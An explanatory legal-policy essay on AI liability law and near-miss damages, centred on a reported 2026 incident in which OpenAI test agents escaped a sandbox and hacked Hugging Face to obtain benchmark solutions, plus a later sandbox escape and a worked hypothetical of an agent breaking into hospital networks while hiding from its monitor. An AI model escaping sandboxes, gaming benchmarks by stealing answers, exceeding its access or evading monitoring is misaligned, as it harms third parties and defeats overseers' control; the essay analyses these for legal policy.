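In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack by the company's AI agents on another firm. The attack did little measurable damage, but the state says it showed a danger to any computer connected to the internet. No current AI law would make a developer pay for that wider danger or direct the money to a fund for AI harm.

### What the law provides in late 2026

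People who lose money because of an AI developer's carelessness can bring an ordinary lawsuit. California also passed a law in 2025 that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The newer AI statutes mostly add penalties that officials collect.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law's definition of a catastrophic risk, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. But developers are penalized for breaking the law's disclosure rules or their own safety plans, and the penalty cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek it, according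 to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Employees who report dangers can sue if their employer violates the law's whistleblower protections, but Regulatory Oversight (2025) explains that they can win only court orders and legal fees. Unlike a relator under the False Claims Act, an employee who reports a danger gets no share of the penalty.

A second California law, SB 813, began as a proposal to limit liability. The 2025 version would have given developers a defense against some civil claims if an approved private organization had certified their systems, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a later version in September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes the signed version as a framework for independent assessments of AI systems. Those assessments could supply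 some of the evidence that a near-miss claim would need.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the act gives private people no right to sue.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger penalties. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. For a developer with sales of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, none of which goes to people the model has harmed.

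Those people may have a claim under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, without proof of carelessness. Only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury, damaged personal property or destroyed personal data, so a hospital could not claim for lost revenue. The directive also lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of a manufacturer that is insolvent or no longer exists, preferably without using public money. A country could create an industry-financed fund for AI victims this way, but the directive does not require it.

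| Law | Who can claim | Who receives the money | Is it earmarked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | The state | Not for victims or AI safety |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | The state | Not for victims or AI safety |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | The EU budget | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injured individuals | The same individuals | Not applicable |
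| California Unfair Competition Law, penalties | Attorney general and local prosecutors | If the attorney general sues, half to the county and half to the state | For enforcing consumer protection law |

The last law in the table is not specific to AI, but it is the one California has used against OpenAI.

### The Illinois proposal to limit liability

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, and OpenAI publicly backed it in April. PPC Land reported that the bill would have protected developers of the most advanced models from civil liability for catastrophes, such as an event that killed or badly hurt at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tomolia, 2026) reports that this protection required the developer not to have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly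 and to have published safety and transparency reports.

Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic, a rival developer, supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and incident reports. SB 3261 would also make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

If a developer worth $40 billion caused a catastrophe by being careless but not reckless, SB 3444 would reduce the most it could lose from $40 billion to zero. With a 0.1 percent chance of such a catastrophe, the bill would remove $40 million of expected liability. It could also undermine a near-miss award. A developer would argue that a court cannot make it pay for risking a harm when it would not be liable for the harm itself. A legislature that wanted both the bill's protection and near-miss awards would have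 to specify how they interact.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, summarized in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, an agent escaped from the sandbox, the isolated environment used for the test. It had apparently inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and it went after those instead of solving the assigned problem. It then exploited two flaws in the software Hugging Face used to process datasets, which exposed credentials and let it run its own code on the company's systems.

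About 700 agents took part. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13, and the activity inside Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days. Even so, the measurable harm was small. Hugging Face said the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. It reported no effect on other models or datasets that its customers use. A claim for damages would therefore mostly cover the cost of investigating the attack and repairing the systems.

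Hugging Face had the strongest claim to that money. California's computer crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, lets a computer's owner recover losses from unauthorized access, including the cost of checking for damage. It also allows punitive damages for malice, fraud or oppression. But the company chose not to sue. According to a Russian news report, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that with about 200 employees it had neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight with a leading AI developer.

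Instead of suing, Delangue asked OpenAI to release complete records of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for outside researchers to build security tools. Jacobs points out in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that he was not asking for cash. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by July 27.

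The computing power would have worked much like a payment to a prevention fund, because most of the benefit would have gone to people other than the victim. But nobody derived the $100 million from an estimate of the risk. It equals the expected harm from a 0.02 percent chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. If the chance had been 0.1 percent, the expected harm would have been $500 million.

### Two lawsuits, neither from the victim

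On September 29, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. As far as LASST knew, no AI agent had hacked LASST's own computers. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, who thought it important that "somebody do it," decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face.

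LASST is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs sue over a business's unlawful practices only if they have lost money or property because of those practices. LASST says it had to divert staff and resources from other work to respond to the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so LASST may have standing in state court. It would have more trouble in federal court because the US Supreme Court rejected standing based on diverted resources in 2024.

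A win for LASST would put no money in a fund. Private plaintiffs cannot collect damages or penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST is asking only for a court order and its legal costs, as Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face* notes. The order would bar OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorized access to other people's computers. What OpenAI knew is important, and LASST alleges that people at the company either knew about the access or were willfully blind to it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

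California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's suit on November 16. California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in an environment they could escape from, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations.

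The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits OpenAI gained through the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The two defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, their penalties would together come to $400,000. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face, they would come to $88 million. Neither figure measures the danger to the public, which is the same under either count.

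The state's other claim could produce something closer to a fund. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the rights of a whole community, and asks the court to make the company abate it. California courts have made companies pay to remove hazards in such cases. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court largely upheld an order requiring three companies to finance a fund to remove lead paint from homes. A judge had set the amount at $1.15 billion, and the companies later settled for $305 million.

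Bonta's complaint says that businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe AI experiments. An abatement fund could pay for some of that protection without a new statute. But the court would base the amount on the cost of removing the hazard, which may have little to do with the expected cost of a catastrophe. A tendency in AI agents to break rules is also harder to find and remove than lead paint.

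### What a near-miss claim would have to prove

If a statute based on Weil's proposal had been in force in July, Hugging Face's losses could have supported a punitive award for the risk of catastrophe. The claimant would have had to prove the expected cost of any catastrophe that OpenAI's testing risked, and how likely the testing was to cause a smaller incident that led to a payment. The second figure is needed because the award must be larger when such incidents are rare.

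OpenAI's record suggests that smaller incidents are not rare, but a developer pays only for those that lead to a claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the break-in the most severe incident the company had discovered, yet the victim, Hugging Face, sought no damages. A rule that relied on the victim to sue would therefore have collected nothing. This is a strong reason to let an attorney general or an agency claim the fund's share even when the victim doesn't want to sue.

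The expected cost of a catastrophe would be much harder to prove. The break-in shows that agents could leave a sandbox, coordinate and attack another company, but not how often agents like these would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in harm. Jacobs reports that some security researchers blame human error, in particular a misconfigured test environment. If they are right, better isolation would remove much of the risk from testing. If the main cause was the agents' willingness to break rules, the danger would exist wherever the model ran, and the expected harm would be larger.

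A later incident suggests problems beyond isolation. According to the state, another agent escaped a sandbox on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, which helps its case, but the training run continued for another two hours, which helps the state's.

OpenAI holds most of the evidence. The state says the company had publicly reported only 27 of its losses of control when the suit began, and that it answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. A near-miss statute should therefore require developers to preserve complete records of serious incidents and give them to the official who assesses the claim. Delangue asked for the same records but had no power to demand them.

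### A worked case with ten hospitals

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that runs large computing jobs. A customer tells the agent to finish a job by morning. The agent runs short of computing power, so it breaks into the networks of ten hospitals and uses their servers, hiding its activity from the software that monitors it. The hospitals have to cancel operations and rebuild their systems. No patient is injured, but each hospital loses $5 million, for a total of $50 million.

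When the developer released the agent, there was a 50 percent chance of an incident like this one and a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $500 billion of harm. The expected harm was therefore $25 million from the smaller incident and $500 million from the catastrophe, or $525 million in total.

Under current California law, the hospitals could sue for their $50 million, and the state could seek up to $1 million under SB 53 if the developer had failed to report the incident. When the agent was released, there was a 50 percent chance of an incident, so the developer would have expected to pay about $25.5 million, or about 5 percent of the harm it should have expected.

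Weil's formula divides the expected $500 million cost of the catastrophe by the 50 percent chance of a near miss, so punitive damages come to $1 billion. Adding compensation brings the developer's total to $1.05 billion. Before the incident, it could expect to pay half of that, or $525 million, which equals the expected harm. Halving the chance of catastrophe would save it $250 million on average, so it would buy any safety measure that did this for less.

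The statute lets the hospitals keep 10 percent of the punitive damages. They receive $150 million in all ($50 million in compensation plus $100 million), and the fund receives $900 million. Each hospital gets $15 million after losing $5 million.

The hospitals would probably sue for their own losses even if they kept none of the punitive damages. Their share has to be large enough to make them prove the risk of catastrophe as well. Suppose this costs an extra $15 million, and they think they have an even chance of succeeding. With a 10 percent share, they can expect to receive $50 million, so the attempt is worthwhile. With a 2 percent share, they can expect only $10 million, so they would leave the catastrophe out of the case and the fund would get nothing. The share must be above 3 percent for them to try at all, and a larger one gives them reason to prepare more thoroughly. (If their chance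 really were only even, the award would have to double to keep deterrence the same. The figures below assume that they are certain to win.)

The statute should also require the lawyers' percentage fee to be calculated only on the amount the hospitals keep. A third of the full $1 billion would be $333 million, over three times the hospitals' share.

The hospitals have standing because they lost money. If they all declined to sue, as Hugging Face did, the attorney general could claim the $1 billion as a civil penalty under a statute that allowed it. The hospitals could still sue later for compensation.

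Once the hospitals have their compensation, no victims are waiting for the fund's $900 million. The fund could invest the money and spend 4 percent of it a year, which would provide $36 million annually for safety testing and hospital security. It could instead hold the money in reserve to cover 18 more incidents of this size if the developers responsible could not pay.

The next table shows how the result changes when one part of the case changes. The amounts are in millions of dollars and exclude legal costs. The last column shows what the developer, when it released the agent, would have expected to pay, for comparison with the expected harm of $525 million.

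| Case | Developer pays | Hospitals receive | Fund receives | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 1,050 | 150 | 900 | 525 |
| Private settlement | 600 | 600 | 0 | 300 |
| Settlement with a 90% levy | 1,005 | 145.5 | 859.5 | 502.5 |
| Developer has only $200 million | 200 | 65 | 135 | 100 |
| Court caps the ratio at 9 to 1 | 500 | 95 | 405 | 250 |
| Risk estimate ten times too low | 150 | 60 | 90 | 75 |
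| Risk estimate ten times too high | 10,050 | 1,050 | 9,000 | 5,025 |

### If the parties settle privately

A trial would cost each side $10 million. The hospitals would end up with $140 million, so they will accept anything more than that. The developer would lose $1.06 billion, so it will pay anything less. If they split the difference, they settle for $600 million.

The hospitals end up $450 million better off than they would after a trial, before legal costs, and the developer saves the same amount. The fund loses its whole $900 million. The developer's expected payment when it releases the agent falls to $300 million, so it will pass up safety measures it would have bought if it expected a trial.

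Suppose the statute instead gives the fund 90 percent of everything above the hospitals' $50 million loss, whether the case settles or goes to trial. The hospitals now need a settlement of at least $950 million to match what they would keep after a trial. If the parties again split the difference, they settle for about $1.005 billion and the fund receives nearly $860 million. The levy works well here because both sides know what the hospitals lost. If the developer could persuade a judge that the loss was $250 million, the parties could exempt another $200 million from the levy.

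### If the developer cannot pay

Suppose the developer owes $1.05 billion and has $200 million in assets, no insurance and no other debts. If the hospitals and the fund were each paid the same proportion of what they were owed, the hospitals would receive about $29 million and the fund about $171 million. The hospitals would not recover their $50 million in losses, even though the fund had collected more than enough to cover them. The statute should therefore require compensation to be paid first. The hospitals would then receive their $50 million, and the remaining $150 million would be split, with 10 percent going to the hospitals and 90 percent to the fund.

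Other creditors can change this result. When a company liquidates under US bankruptcy law, punitive damages and penalties rank below ordinary unsecured debts, and a state statute cannot change that order. If the developer also owed lenders $300 million in unsecured debt, the lenders and the hospitals would share the $200 million in proportion to the loans and compensation owed. The hospitals would receive about $29 million and the fund would get nothing.

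An industry pool could supply the hospitals' missing $21 million at little cost to each member. Making the pool also pay the fund's $900 million is harder to justify, because no victim needs that money and careful competitors would pay much of it.

The pool would not restore the developer's own incentive. Halving the chance of catastrophe would reduce the developer's liability from $1.05 billion to $550 million, but the developer would still lose all $200 million after an incident. It would save nothing until it cut the chance of catastrophe by 85 percent, from 0.1 to 0.015 percent.

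The law can prevent this by acting before release. It could require the developer to prove that it could pay $1.05 billion from its own assets or insurance. It could also charge the developer the expected $525 million in advance. A developer with $200 million could then release the agent only if it persuaded investors that the agent was worth investing the rest.

### If a court limits the ratio

The original award has a ratio of 20 to 1. A court that applied a limit of 9 to 1 would reduce the punitive damages to $450 million. The hospitals would receive $95 million and the fund $405 million. The expected payment would fall to less than half of the expected harm. With a limit of 1 to 1, the fund would receive only $45 million.

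The cap also changes which precautions are worth buying for the developer. Suppose one measure would halve the chance of catastrophe, preventing $250 million of expected harm. The uncapped award would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, which is still above the cap, so the measure would save the developer nothing. A second measure would halve the damage an incident does to hospitals without changing the chance of catastrophe. It would prevent only $12.5 million of expected harm, but it would save the developer $125 million on average by cutting the compensation to $25 million and the capped punitive damages to $225 million.

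A capped award can therefore encourage developers to make near misses look smaller. A civil penalty for the missing $550 million would correct this if it were based on the catastrophic risk and courts did not strike it down as an excessive fine. The state would need to prove the same probability that the hospitals had to prove, but the amount would no longer depend on how badly the hospitals were hurt.

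### If the risk estimate is wrong by a factor of ten

Suppose the true chance of catastrophe was 0.1 percent but the jury estimates it at 0.01 percent. The punitive award falls to $100 million. A safety measure that costs $100 million and halves the true risk is still worth buying from society's point of view. But if the developer expects juries to make this error, the measure saves it only $25 million, so the developer doesn't buy the measure.

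If the jury instead puts the chance at 1 percent, the award is $10 billion and each hospital receives $105 million for a $5 million loss. A developer that expected this error might spend up to $2.5 billion on a measure that prevents $250 million of expected harm. An agent that brought society $2 billion of benefits and $525 million of expected harm would be worth releasing, but a developer that expected to pay $5 billion might abandon it.

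Weil's argument that errors in both directions will cancel out does not hold when juries' estimates are wrong by a large multiple. A developer that thought the two errors were equally likely would expect to pay about $5.1 billion after an incident, nearly five times the correct amount, because the overestimate adds $9 billion to its payment and the underestimate removes only $900 million.

An error about the probability of the near miss would change the award just as much. If the jury thought the chance of the hospital incident had been 5 percent instead of 50 percent, the award would again be $10 billion. But this probability is easier to check, because testing can show how often an agent breaks into other systems when it runs short of computing power.

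An independent assessor could estimate both probabilities before release, and the statute could use those estimates unless someone proved that the developer had hidden evidence. The estimates might still be wrong by a factor of ten. But before the developer knew whether any hospital would sue, it would know how much it would have to pay and could reduce that amount by showing that it had made the agent safer.
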